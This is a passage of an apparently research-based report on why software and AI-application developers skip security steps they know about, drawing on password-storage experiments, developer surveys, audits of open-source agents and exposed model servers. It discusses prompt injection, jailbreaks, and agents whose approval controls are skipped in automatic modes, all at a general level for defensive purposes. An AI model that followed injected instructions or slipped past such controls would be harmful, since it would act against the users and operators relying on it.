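The request for security reminds people who had not thought about it, such as the student who saw the task as just putting information into tables. It also tells people who had already thought about security that the client wants it. The experiments cannot separate these effects. Several freelancers said the client should specify security in the task description, and one asked where the requirements mentioned it, in case he had missed it. A checklist might be enough for people who had not thought about security, but those who had are waiting for someone to make it part of the job.

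When programmers add a security step on request, it shows that they can carry out the step, but not that they already knew of it and chose to skip it. In the study by Yardim and colleagues, 32 freelancers who were not asked to store passwords securely submitted code that stored them in plain text. After the researchers asked them to fix it, 28 hashed the passwords, and 16 of those met the standard of good industry practice. But they could use the web and AI assistants, and some may have learned about hashing only then. In the 2018 experiment, every student who succeeded had copied security code from a website.

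Screen recordings sometimes come closer to showing that a programmer chose to leave out a security step. In a smaller laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues, one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and received several suggestions for making the program work, including a recommendation to use bcrypt. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt. In the interview, the student claimed not to have been aware of security, and said that they would have stored the password securely if they had been working in a company.

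Programmers' attention to security also seems to depend on how much else they have to do. Naiakshina and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Acar and colleagues, in which 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub completed three short tasks, one of which was to fill in a single function that stores a user's credentials. The instructions did not ask for security, yet only 17.4% stored the passwords in plain text. The comparison is loose because these volunteers were more experienced than the Bonn students, but it fits the idea that security is a secondary task. A programmer who spends the day getting a web application to run may not think about how to store passwords safely, but is likely to do so when storing a password is the whole assignment.

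*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) warns that constant prompting can wear developers out, which the literature calls security fatigue. If a client sent a separate reminder for each of 40 protections, programmers would probably stop reading them. The same paper found developers who stored passwords insecurely while believing they were following best practice, and they would not have learned of the mistake from a general request for security.

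### Do employers ask?

Some participants assumed that security was somebody else's responsibility. One student said that in a company there is "definitely another person that understood these kinds of things". If so, the experiments would be a poor guide to finished products, since a colleague might catch the plain text before release. The freelancers had less of an excuse, because their client had told them that its only developer was gone.

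Ryan and colleagues surveyed programmers in 59 countries and analysed 962 responses. They asked which of 12 common security activities each respondent's workplace carried out, including automatic code scanning, basic attempts to break the software, and hiring outsiders to attack it. The median workplace carried out 6 of the 12, while 2.4% carried out all of them and 4.7% carried out none. Even in medium-sized organisations, fewer than 40% of respondents knew of anyone testing whether security features worked, for example by checking whether an ordinary user could reach an administrator's functions.

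About 65% of respondents had a lot or a great deal of interest in writing secure software, but only 22% said they knew that much about how to do it. Just over 60% had never been offered any training in software security or privacy. These figures suggest that programmers lack security knowledge at least as much as they fail to use what they know.

The results also suggest that the employer matters more than the individual. The researchers combined several answers into a measure of whether the workplace gave people time and support for security, talked about it and treated it as a priority. This measure had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of security activities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.31 for the programmer's own knowledge and 0.20 for interest. But the 0.63 figure is partly circular, because the same person answered both sets of questions,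 and someone whose team scans its code and hires outside testers will naturally say that the team takes security seriously.

Programmers whose workplaces have security procedures may still lack time to use them. Among respondents whose workplaces had all 12 activities, 91% said that their team gave security high priority, yet 59% spent about two hours a week or less on security. That may be enough where good habits have made security part of ordinary work. One respondent, however, said that the team recorded bugs and fixes in the right system but nobody had enough time to check that the fixes worked.

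A team whose code has been breached almost certainly knows the risk, so its response to the attack is also informative. More than half of the affected individuals and teams improved their practices permanently. About a quarter made no improvements, and the rest made changes but abandoned them within a few months. This last group evidently knew what to do and was willing to start. They may have tired of the effort, or their managers may have lost interest once the crisis had passed, but the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

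Ryan and colleagues also draw on a 2019 survey by Assal and Chiasson of 123 North American developers. The survey found that the two strongest deterrents to secure coding were a perception that security was irrelevant to the work and "competing priorities and no plan". The first has little to do with effort. The second sounds like both a strained compliance budget and a failure of management, since a programmer on a team with no plan may have time for security and still not know which part of it is her responsibility.

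Surveys like these depend on what programmers say about themselves and their teams, and the password studies give reason for caution about such self-reports. In the 2019 study, 30 freelancers said that they store passwords securely without being asked, but 14 of them had just handed in an insecure first version. Among the students who were asked to store passwords securely and believed that they had done so, 9 of 14 said that they would have done the same unasked, but only 2 of the 20 students who weren't asked tried. The survey's respondents were also volunteers, most of whom heard about it from popular programming experts, whose followers may work in better-run places than average.

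### Deadlines

If programmers skip security because they run out of time, a tighter deadline should make them skip more of it. Office staff seemed to respond to time pressure this way when they said they would email a restricted archive rather than wait a week for permission. Programmers usually face a different choice, in which the secure version of the code takes somewhat longer to write and nobody outside the team sees the difference.

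None of the password experiments assigned different deadlines to different groups. The closest evidence comes from a failed pilot for the 2017 study, in which the researchers told seven students that the work would take about four to five hours, and eight at most. It took five and a half on average. Students who had not finished after five hours became frustrated and gave up, and the researchers received programs that neither worked nor protected the passwords. The interviews suggested that timing was a major reason.

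An earlier pilot with a similar task had also taken five and a half hours on average without this problem. The announced time seems to have discouraged people, rather than the actual limit, which was eight hours. For the main study Naiakshina and colleagues advertised the full eight hours, and the problem disappeared. But they also raised the pay from 60 to 100 euros, provided food and explained more clearly when the task was complete, so any of these changes may have helped.

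The pilot is also weak evidence for the compliance budget because the model predicts that people short of time will finish the main task and drop the secondary one, but these students often finished neither. To show that deadlines make people drop security in particular, researchers would have to ask all participants to store passwords securely, give a randomly chosen half less time, and find that this half still wrote working programs but stored passwords less securely than the others.

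Generous deadlines do not seem to solve the problem. Naiakshina and colleagues describe a study by Bau and colleagues in which eight freelancers had 35 days to build a photo-sharing site for youth sports. The instructions said that the law required the site to be secure because it would hold pictures of children. Two of the eight still stored passwords in plain text. That is a smaller share than among the students who were asked to store passwords securely, where 8 of 20 failed to hash them, but eight people are too few to show that the extra weeks made a difference.

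The freelancers in the 2019 study had no deadline from the client, but one still gave lack of time as a reason for putting features before security. The researchers suspect that he was weighing costs and benefits or was busy with other jobs. A freelancer on a fixed fee could spend the hours that hashing takes on other paid work, and so may be short of time even when the client sets no deadline.

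## How often do builders of AI applications leave out safety steps they know about?

Nobody has directly counted how often developers of AI applications leave out safety steps they know about. In the password experiments, researchers could read a programmer's code, ask the programmer to add the missing protection and then interview them about it. The studies of LLM applications are less complete. A missing step is an example of the knowledge-action gap only if the developer knew about it, and it supports the compliance budget only if the developer left it out because of the effort. Surveys and interviews give some idea of what developers know and what gets in their way, but they rely on developers to describe their own work accurately. Examining code and servers is a better way to find out which steps are missing, but it provides almost no evidence of why developers left them out.

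### What developers say they do

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that somebody else trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and analysed 16 of the interviews, since the other two contained no useful answers. They recruited 13 of the developers by contacting 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The other five were the researchers' own contacts.

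The researchers then used the interview themes to write a 43-question survey for people who work in IT. They recruited 130 people through Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and kept 86 after removing those who lacked experience, described their projects unconvincingly or failed an attention check. About 71% of the 86 described a project that processes language, so the sample includes some people who build other things, such as image recognition.

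Respondents rated how important it was to address eight kinds of failure, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). The three that concerned training data and storage had average ratings between 4.35 and 4.56. The table shows the other five. Its last column comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Gao and colleagues sorted all 874 incidents it held in January 2025, putting some under more than one heading.

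| Failure | Average importance, out of 5 | Rated it very or extremely important | Share of 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of private data | 4.55 | 87% | 2.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 87% | 27.7% |
| Unreliable output | 4.27 | 87% | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 78% | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 81% | 30.9% |

Respondents also rated their use of various practices from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"), with separate ratings for problems with data, the model's behaviour and misuse. Testing averaged 3.22 for the model's behaviour and 2.94 for misuse, a statistically significant difference of moderate size. 16% of respondents gave testing low priority for the model's behaviour, compared with 27% for misuse. This suggests that the developers of a shop's chatbot are more likely to check whether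 it gives wrong or offensive answers than whether a customer can use it to cause harm.

Still, an average of 2.94 out of 4 is far from neglect. Averages for individual practices ranged from 2.86, for collecting users' reports of failures, to 3.25, for checking the quality of datasets. Only 12.8% said they never collected users' reports of failures.

Subtracting the practice scores from the importance scores would be wrong because the two scales have different lengths and labels. The percentages are more useful. If 87% of respondents considered malicious use very or extremely important and 27% gave testing for misuse low priority, the two groups add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must be in both. That is about 12 of the 86 people, assuming that both percentages cover the same respondents, and the true overlap may be larger. This is probably the closest measure of the gap that the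 published figures allow. But respondents who gave testing low priority may still have done some, and a person can worry about misuse without knowing how to test for it.

The survey answers are also self-reports, which proved unreliable in the password studies. In the interviews, 14 of the 16 developers said they test for failures, but they meant very different things by it. One picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another scored answers automatically for privacy problems and sent the low-scoring ones to human reviewers. Both could have given the same answer on the survey. A third admitted to working on "the problems that I see" and not on those he didn't expect, which are the ones misuse testing is supposed to find.

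Only 7 of the 16 interviewees mentioned filtering the model's inputs or outputs. Some of the other nine may also do it, because an hour-long interview doesn't cover everything a developer does. Gao and colleagues limited the survey to practices that at least half of the interviewees had named, so they didn't ask the 86 respondents about output filters.

Gao and colleagues argue that developers pay too little attention to misuse, because irresponsible use received the lowest importance score but appeared in almost a third of the incidents. That conclusion seems too strong. The lowest score was still 4.21 out of 5. The database depends on what people notice and report, so a chatbot's embarrassing public mistake is more likely to appear than a quiet data leak. About a fifth of the incidents involve safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, compared with 9% of the projects in the survey.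 An incident can also happen after a developer has taken every recommended step, so the 874 cases don't establish that anyone left a step out, let alone knowingly.

### What gets in their way

Survey respondents also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each of 11 obstacles made it hard to deal with AI failures. The table includes seven of these obstacles and the number of interviewees who had raised each.

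| Obstacle | Average agreement, out of 5 | Interviewees who raised it, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor documentation of models and datasets | 4.26 | 4 |
| Too few staff | 4.26 | 5 |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 4.21 | 3 |
| Unreliable methods | 4.13 | 7 |
| Unclear policies | 4.01 | 6 |
| Too little time and money | 4.00 | 6 |
| Protection that makes the product perform worse | 3.72 | 3 |

In the survey, a lack of time and money ranked near the bottom of the list of problems, with 74% agreeing that it was one, compared with 83% for a lack of staff and 86% for gaps in knowledge. Documentation tied with staff for the highest average. One might expect time to rank near the top if it were the main reason developers skip steps.

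However, the top six rows are within about a quarter of a point of each other, and Gao and colleagues don't report whether the differences between obstacles are statistically significant. The order was also different in the interviews, where more people mentioned time and money than documentation or staff. Respondents agreed that nearly everything on the list was a challenge, so some of them may have tended to agree with any statement in the survey.

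The categories are also hard to keep apart. A shortage of staff is partly a shortage of effort, because a smaller team has fewer hours for testing. But the interviewee quoted on this point complained of having no specialist in AI safety, and extra hours from the existing team wouldn't supply one. Poor documentation can add work too, because a developer who has no record of how a model fails has to find out by testing it. One interviewee said that published benchmarks often didn't match the subjects his project dealt with, so he couldn't rely on them instead. Unclear rules can also add work. Another interviewee's rules forbade any "untrusted third-party library" without properly defining the term, so the team sometimes had to decide what it meant.

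The survey therefore gives only weak support to the idea that developers skip steps because of the effort involved. The researchers asked what makes the work difficult, but a developer who finds testing difficult may do it anyway. They did not ask respondents to name a step they had skipped and explain why, which might have shown whether the reason was effort or a lack of knowledge, authority or incentive.

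### Leaving safety to the company that made the model

Eight of the 16 interviewees trusted, to some extent, that the companies behind their models, datasets and services had prevented failures. One said that many people choose models from Meta, and that with these "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Four relied on outside resources such as popular models and libraries. The student in the password study similarly assumed that a real company would have somebody else to look after security.

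The models' safety training partly justifies this trust. But Meta cannot know that a particular shop has given its chatbot a tool for cancelling orders, or which customers may use it. Only the shop's developers can restrict that tool.

In a study by Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, an engineer at Microsoft made a related mistake. He described his product as having three guardrails: the model's own training, written instructions to be polite and avoid legal or medical questions, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues count only the filter as a real guardrail, and warn that engineers may feel safer than they are.

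A developer who thinks the model's training already covers a risk may leave out a filter without realizing anything is missing. That developer lacks knowledge, so the case falls outside the knowledge-action gap. But relying on a reputable supplier is also a sensible way to save effort, and a busy developer has a motive not to look too closely at what the supplier covers. We can't tell from the interviews whether lack of knowledge or saving effort is the more common reason.

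### What the code shows

Developers can exaggerate how much they test, so it helps to look for the tests themselves. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the May 2026 versions of 157 open-source agents that could take actions such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Each project had at least 100 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The researchers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded the protections they found.

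| What the project's files contained | Projects, of 157 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87% |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 | 61% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or scenarios resembling attacks | 78 | 50% |
| Tests with prompt injections, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5% |

A security test checks that the agent can't cross some boundary, whereas a conventional test might check that the program saves a setting correctly. For example, browser-use, which lets a model operate a web browser, has tests that check that the agent can't open forbidden sites and that the program removes password fields from its record of a page. The last row covers attempts to manipulate the model itself, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

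Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which text from a web page, file or tool could influence a later action that might do harm. Of these, 44 (97.8%) had no test that used prompt injection or a similar attack. They list browser-use among the 44. Its developers have written tests for several other ways the agent could go wrong, so general indifference to security is a poor explanation for the missing test. They have probably heard of prompt injection, since it is at the top of OWASP's list, but nothing in the code confirms that.

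Controls on what the agent may do were much more common than tests of whether an attacker could manipulate it. Of the 148 projects in which the model could cause commands to run on the user's computer, 137 had an approval or authorisation control. That count is generous because it includes login checks as well as requests for a person's approval. Of the same 148 projects, 103 could run commands in a restricted environment that limits the damage. Dai and colleagues also found that controls often cover one route to an action and miss another. An agent might ask permission before running a command in its normal mode but run the same command without asking in an automatic mode.

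Developers could be adding approval controls and leaving out injection tests because they have limited effort to spend. A developer can write an approval step once, and it protects users from the model's ordinary mistakes as well as from attackers. Users also notice it, and would complain if an agent deleted their files without asking. An injection test helps only against attackers, users never see it, and somebody has to invent the attacks and run them repeatedly.

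But developers with plenty of spare time might make the same choice. They may think the precaution isn't worth the effort, as in Herley's phishing example. They may also have taken the more important step first, by following OWASP's advice to plan for injections that succeed.

A missing test is evidence only that the step is absent from the files the researchers could read. A developer may have attacked the agent by hand without saving a record. A company may keep its adversarial tests in a private repository, or rely on a filter that the model provider runs. Even if nobody did any of this, the files would look the same whether the developers had never heard of prompt injection, had planned a test and run out of time, or had decided that approval controls were enough. We therefore can't tell from the repository whether they knew of the step or whether they skipped it because of the effort.

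Researchers could learn more by comparing the code with what developers wrote while working on it. Many open-source projects list and discuss their tasks publicly. If a maintainer wrote that the project should have injection tests but that the tests would have to wait until after the release, that would be evidence of what the maintainer knew and why they left the tests out. Interviews with the maintainers of the 149 projects without such tests would also help, though people may give better reasons afterwards than they had at the time.

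The counts are approximate. Dai and colleagues used automated searches and LLM-written summaries to find relevant files, then checked these by hand, but didn't measure how often two reviewers would classify the same file the same way. A few errors would barely affect a comparison between 137 and 8. The result may not apply to commercial products, however, since the sample consists of popular open-source projects, many of them tools for programmers.

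### Servers without a login

Outsiders can detect some missing protections over the internet. A developer who downloads a model and runs it on their own server must decide who may use it. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs for running models or for building and managing services around them. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services that anyone on the internet could reach.

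This figure is a poor measure of how many services lacked protection, because a page that demands a password also counts as reachable. Hou and colleagues therefore sent requests, without logging in, to a sample of services for each of 13 programs. Of the 384 services tested that used Ollama, a popular program for running models, 309 (about 80%) responded. So did 29 of the 36 that used Llamafile, a much rarer program. For each of the other 11 programs, the share was below 17%.

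If the sample was representative, about 125,000 of the 155,423 Ollama services would have responded to anyone. The same calculation gives about 8,000 services for the other 12 programs combined, so Ollama accounts for roughly 94% of the estimated total. In 57% of the Ollama sample, the parts of the service that generate text responded, so a stranger could probably have used the model at the owner's expense.

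Ollama's default settings seem to explain the large difference between programs better than careless owners do, since carelessness would produce such a difference only if careless people preferred Ollama. According to Hou and colleagues, Ollama does not require a login by default, so the owner has to add one. They contrast this with a secure default, a protection that is on unless someone turns it off. Only 2 of the 381 sampled services that used Open WebUI, a program people often install alongside Ollama, responded without a login. That may reflect stricter protection, although Hou and colleagues note that some of these servers may expose only a web page, not the programming interface they tested.

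The measurement is good evidence that a protection was missing, but it doesn't show that the owners knew about it. Hou and colleagues blame insecure defaults, poor documentation and limited awareness. They think many owners assume a program on their own machine is private when its network settings have exposed it to the internet. They did not ask any owners, so this is an informed guess. If they are right, most of these cases fall outside the knowledge-action gap, because someone who believes a service is private has no reason to add a login.

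The number of services is also a poor guide to how many people made this mistake. More than 6,000 of the services shared one domain name and ran on two internet addresses, which suggests that somebody copied the same setup many times. Some of the others may be private experiments that never had customers.

### A company that makes the work compulsory

The Microsoft study is earlier and covers a company with far more resources than most deployers. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers, managers and data scientists who were adding LLMs to Microsoft products. They then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to code repositories containing LLM code, and received 332 responses, 182 of them to the part about LLMs.

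Among these respondents, 55.9% reported using safety evaluations and 48% reported misuse testing, which Microsoft calls red teaming. Fewer had tried setting up extensive guardrails (44.2%) or automatic alerts for when something goes wrong (36.4%). Only 2.9% of respondents had tried guardrails and not found them useful.

These figures describe people rather than products, which may be why they seem low for a company with its own safety specialists. An engineer whose colleague had installed the filter could truthfully say that she had never set one up. Microsoft also maintained a shared set of guardrails to reduce the work for individual teams. The survey therefore doesn't show that more than half of Microsoft's LLM products had no guardrails, and it is only weak evidence that safety steps were missing.

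Survey respondents could say that they "would like to try" a technique, which implies that they knew of it but had not yet used it. The share who gave this answer could have come close to measuring the knowledge-action gap, but Nahar and colleagues report the share who had tried each technique, not the share who wanted to.

Of the respondents, 76.6% reported the burden of manual work in testing and evaluation. Nahar and colleagues also write that practitioners with a heavy workload often treat responsible AI, Microsoft's term for work on safety, fairness and privacy, as a secondary priority. This closely matches the compliance budget's account of secondary tasks, but they cite earlier research for this claim and did not test whether busier teams at Microsoft skipped more steps.

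Microsoft also limited how much its teams could skip. Before releasing any feature that used an LLM, a team needed approval from the company's internal Deployment Safety Board, which confirmed that the team had carried out the standard checks. One interviewee said all the testing, evaluation and sign-off affected how quickly the team could release each update.

The requirement also applied to changes of model, which the providers' advice to developers barely covers. An interviewee explained that after each change the team had to rerun its evaluations, repeat the misuse testing and get the board's approval again before it could compare the new model with the old one on real users. This is a lot of work, and some employees found the process bureaucratic. But a team could not release its product without the checks, so the time they took was part of the time needed to finish the main job.

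## Is shortage of effort the cause, or is it missing knowledge, authority or incentive?

Suppose the online shop releases its chatbot without testing it on emails that contain hidden instructions. Its developer may have had no effort left after getting the order system to work. She may not have known that a stranger's email can steer the model. She may have wanted to run the test but lacked the authority to delay the release. Or the shop may gain nothing from the test, because the customers whose addresses leak bear most of the harm and may never learn where the leak came from. Each cause leaves the same vulnerability in the product but needs a different remedy.

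### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the skipped step under each explanation if somebody tries one of four remedies and changes nothing else.

| Reason for skipping the step | Train developers | Make the step cheaper | Name a responsible person | Make the firm pay for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has no effort to spare | No help, and the course takes time | Helps a lot | Helps only if that person gets the hours | Helps if the firm pays for more hours |
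| The developer does not understand the risk | Helps a lot, if the course covers this risk | Little help, unless the protection is on by default | Helps if that person understands the risk | Helps slowly, as the firm looks for someone who knows |
| The developer cannot delay a release | No help | Helps if the step no longer causes a delay | Helps a lot, if that person can stop a release | Helps if managers start to listen |
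| The firm gains nothing from the step | No help | Helps only if the cost falls below the firm's small gain | Little help, since the firm can overrule that person | Helps a lot |

Making a step easier can help whichever of these is the cause, so a tool's success is weak evidence of why people skipped the step before. For example, *Privy* (2025) describes a tool that helps people who aren't privacy experts assess the privacy risks of an idea for an AI product. Many of them produced assessments good enough to start a useful conversation with an expert. They also said that the tool had made them more aware of privacy problems. The tool both supplies knowledge and saves work, so the result is consistent with a shortage of either knowledge or effort.

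Training is a more informative test, because it should work only if developers lack knowledge. But a course may also fail because it was bad or because nobody paid attention.

### Teams that had taken the course

The best evidence for missing knowledge comes from a secure-programming contest. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, analysed 94 of the programs teams entered. Each team had about two weeks to build a secure log, a link between a cash machine and its bank, or a shared database with rules about who could read what. Teams earned points for features and speed, and lost points when rivals broke into their programs. The researchers spent six months sorting 182 distinct security holes by cause.

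Only 21% of the programs had a vulnerability caused by a simple programming error in an otherwise correct approach, while 78% had at least one that the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of security. In half of the programs, the team had not attempted some necessary protection. In 44%, the team had chosen a suitable protection but set it up wrongly. For example, one team used a counter to make the encryption of each message different, but the counter restarted with every transaction.

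Teams tended to leave out the protections that were hard to think of, which were not always the ones that took the most work. Of the 79 programs that needed encryption, only 5 lacked it, but 23 lacked a check for whether somebody had altered the encrypted data. Adding that check is usually a small job once the encryption works, so a shortage of effort probably doesn't explain why teams left it out.

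However, Votipka and colleagues had only the code as evidence. When a team had not attempted a protection, the researchers presumed it hadn't realised the protection was necessary. That seems doubtful for the shared database, because the contest's instructions specified nine checks on who could do what, and 10 of the 15 database teams left out at least one. A team that skips some items on a written list may have lost track or run out of time.

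In one case, the team clearly knew about the protection. It switched off its database software's automatic check for tampering, noting that the change would "improve performance". The contest rewarded speed, so this looks like a response to incentives, but the software's documentation was unclear and the team may have believed another check was still running.

Most of the teams in the contest had just taken a series of online courses, and the lecture slides covered every protection that the contest required. Of these teams, 55% still left out at least one of the less obvious protections. The researchers found no significant difference in security between teams that had taken the courses and teams that had not, or between more and less experienced programmers. Either the lectures had not given people knowledge they could use, or the teams had the knowledge and did not act on it. Only the second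 would be a knowledge-action gap, and we cannot tell from the code which it was.

### Having heard of a risk and knowing what stops it

A developer can know what prompt injection is without knowing how to defend against it. She might add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in emails, consider the problem solved, and leave the chatbot with a tool that can refund any order. If she does this because she doesn't know OWASP's advice to limit what the model can do after a successful injection, the cause is a lack of knowledge. Researchers who surveyed her only on whether she had heard of prompt injection would wrongly count her as having skipped a safety step she knew.

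The closest evidence on this distinction concerns privacy. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024 for *We are not Future-ready*. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems, and 11 added AI features to other products. The interviewers showed them 19 ways to reduce privacy risks, such as removing personal details from training data or putting guardrails around a model. Most developers were familiar with many of these methods, but few had used them, apart from common ones such as anonymisation.

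The developers' knowledge was shallow in places, although this looks like a large knowledge-action gap. They gave widely varying answers about which methods worked best, and few had a view on which worked worst. Klymenko and colleagues suggest that developers may recognise a method without being able to judge how well it works. The 25 developers also disagreed about which privacy risks were most urgent, ranking five kinds of risk in 23 different orders.

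The measure of familiarity can also overstate what developers knew before the study. They rated their knowledge of each method after an interview in which the researchers had shown them the list with definitions, so someone who first learned of a method in the interview could truthfully tick "heard of it" on the questionnaire.

Among their reasons for not using a method, the developers described several of the more advanced ones as slow, expensive or harmful to the model's performance. One said that adopting the technical protections was "just a matter of effort". But when the researchers asked what would help, 14 wanted clearer regulations, standards or guidelines, 11 wanted better tools, and 10 wanted more education. Clear guidelines could help a developer who doesn't know what to do, save time for one who would otherwise have to work it out, and give another something to show a reluctant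 manager.

Developers can also know about a risk and fail to think of it at the right moment. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI assistant. The task had security pitfalls not mentioned in the instructions. None of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt, though elsewhere the paper gives the number who didn't ask as 12. Those who didn't ask included people who had described the relevant dangers minutes earlier. Only two of the 14 noticed a security problem that nobody had pointed out.

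One of those two asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack that he hadn't considered. The question takes a few seconds, so the other engineers probably didn't leave it out to save effort. Ignorance does not explain it well either, since some of them had just talked about the danger. They were doing ordinary programming, not building LLM applications, and one admitted that he would not have been satisfied with the same result at work. Still, they behaved like the students who could explain password hashing but did not use it until somebody asked. Neither group fits neatly into the table's four rows, and a reminder might have been enough to get them to act.

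### A large trial of training

Employers often respond to security mistakes with more training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually good test of this approach at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that email, and either plain text or interactive. In the fifth, the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

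Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with about 31% for one about vacation policy. The centre also required everyone to take an annual general security course, and people who had taken it within the past month did no better than those who were overdue.

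By the logic of the table, this counts against missing knowledge as the main cause. But more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of an employer offering this kind of training, but weak evidence about what would happen if people learned the material. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than people in the same groups who did not finish one, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

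Employees in the trial completed 23% of first training sessions and 24% of repeat sessions. If each training page had used up some of their compliance budget, the completion rate should have fallen over the months. Ho and colleagues conclude that fatigue from the training was not the main problem and that people probably treated security as a secondary task from the start. A shortage of time could still have played a part, since a nurse who was as busy in June as in January would close the page both times.

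Office and hospital staff are an imperfect comparison for developers, because a person who clicks on a phishing link has usually been fooled by an attacker rather than knowingly skipped a safety step. She also has to judge every email correctly in the middle of other work. A developer can plan an injection test in advance, look up how to do it and save it to run again with every new version, so one successful lesson could help a developer much more. However, the contest teams had chosen to enter a security competition, and their courses made no detectable difference either.

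### Engineers who knew the fix

If developers mainly lack authority, we should find people who understand a problem and have a solution but cannot get permission to use it. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes several. It is based on a survey of 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviews with 21 of them. Many of the concerns were about whether a product should exist at all, such as software for military drones, and have little to do with skipped safety steps. But some engineers had wanted to make a specific, fairly modest change.

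One engineer worked on an app that tracked employees' locations. Since most employees would install it on their own phones, he proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as "too much work". Another engineer was told to round off the coordinates of houses in software that decided who could get flood insurance, which could wrongly exclude some houses. He suggested that the program flag borderline houses for review. The client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work as instructed, and he resigned.

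Both engineers lacked the power to decide. More training would not have helped them, because they knew about the problem and had worked out a solution. A shortage of effort does not explain the result either, since they were offering to do more work.

Engineers sometimes got their way. One refused to install a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and the managers reconsidered whether the update was necessary. The engineer from the insurance case had more success when he reported an apparent fault in software for simulating construction cranes, which the company investigated at once. Several well-publicised crane accidents had recently made everyone nervous.

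The crane and insurance cases suggest that authority and incentive are hard to tell apart because an engineer needs very little authority when the employer already wants the problem fixed. In both cases, the same engineer raised a concern about a possible error that could hurt people outside the company. In the crane case the company listened, probably because another accident would have hurt its business too, while the insurance client saw no harm to itself.

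Engineers' power to object also depended on their lives outside work. Savings or family support made objecting easier, while dependants, debts or a visa tied to the job made it harder. Naming a responsible person may therefore change little if that person can lose their job for delaying a release.

We cannot tell from these stories how common the problem is, because Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns to report and heard only the engineers' side. In a broader survey of 421 developers, covered in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Developers can feel such regret for reasons other than a lack of power, so the survey shows only that these concerns are widespread.

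### What holds back privacy work on AI products

Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, studied a group closer to the developers of LLM applications. They interviewed 35 people at 25 companies who had worked on privacy in consumer AI products, including chatbots and recommendation systems. The table shows some of the obstacles the interviewees mentioned. The last column is this report's attempt, not the researchers', to match each obstacle to the four explanations.

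| Obstacle to privacy work | People who mentioned it, of 35 | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 19 | Effort or incentive |
| Features and user experience came first | 9 | Incentive |
| Careers rewarded other things | 7 | Incentive |
| Little privacy education in the company | 6 | Knowledge |
| Another team was responsible for privacy | 5 | Authority or knowledge |
| No power over the decision | 3 | Authority |

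Extra work was by far the most common complaint, which seems to support the compliance budget explanation. But 19 people said regulations and company policy were a reason they did privacy work, and one described it as something "we don't do by choice". Developers made the effort when the law or a review team required it. Several said the work then stopped at the legal minimum. A designer who wanted to go further met resistance from colleagues because the product was already compliant.

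The complaint about extra work is partly a complaint about incentives. One technical lead said that people who take the time to do privacy properly finish less of their other work and get promoted more slowly. An engineer said his company always rewarded delivering things quickly, so privacy and even security became an afterthought. These people would have had more effort to spare for privacy if their managers had counted it as part of the job.

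The six mentions of missing knowledge probably understate its importance, because people seldom complain about a danger they have never heard of. Lee and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely brought up privacy risks specific to AI, such as attacks that reconstruct the personal data used to train a model. Eighteen of the 35 interviewees had received privacy training from their employers, but they often described it as too general to help with their products. The interviewees had all taken part in discussions of privacy before the study, so other developers probably know less.

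### Whose budget is it?

The evidence separates some of these explanations fairly well. The location-tracking engineer knew the risk, had a fix and was willing to build it, so he lacked authority. The contest teams that encrypted their data but did not check it for tampering probably lacked usable knowledge. Effort and incentive are much harder to separate, because the firm influences both. When the engineer's manager said the fix was too much work, he may have meant that the team had no time left, or that the company wanted the team to work on something it could sell instead.

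An experiment could help distinguish a shortage of time from a lack of incentive. A large company could give some randomly chosen teams a day a week for safety work, without checking how they used the day or changing how it evaluated their work. If those teams began testing for prompt injection, a shortage of time had been holding them back. If they spent the day on new features, the problem was more likely incentive, or they didn't know which tests to run. None of these studies ran such an experiment, nor did the survey in which AI developers rated their obstacles.

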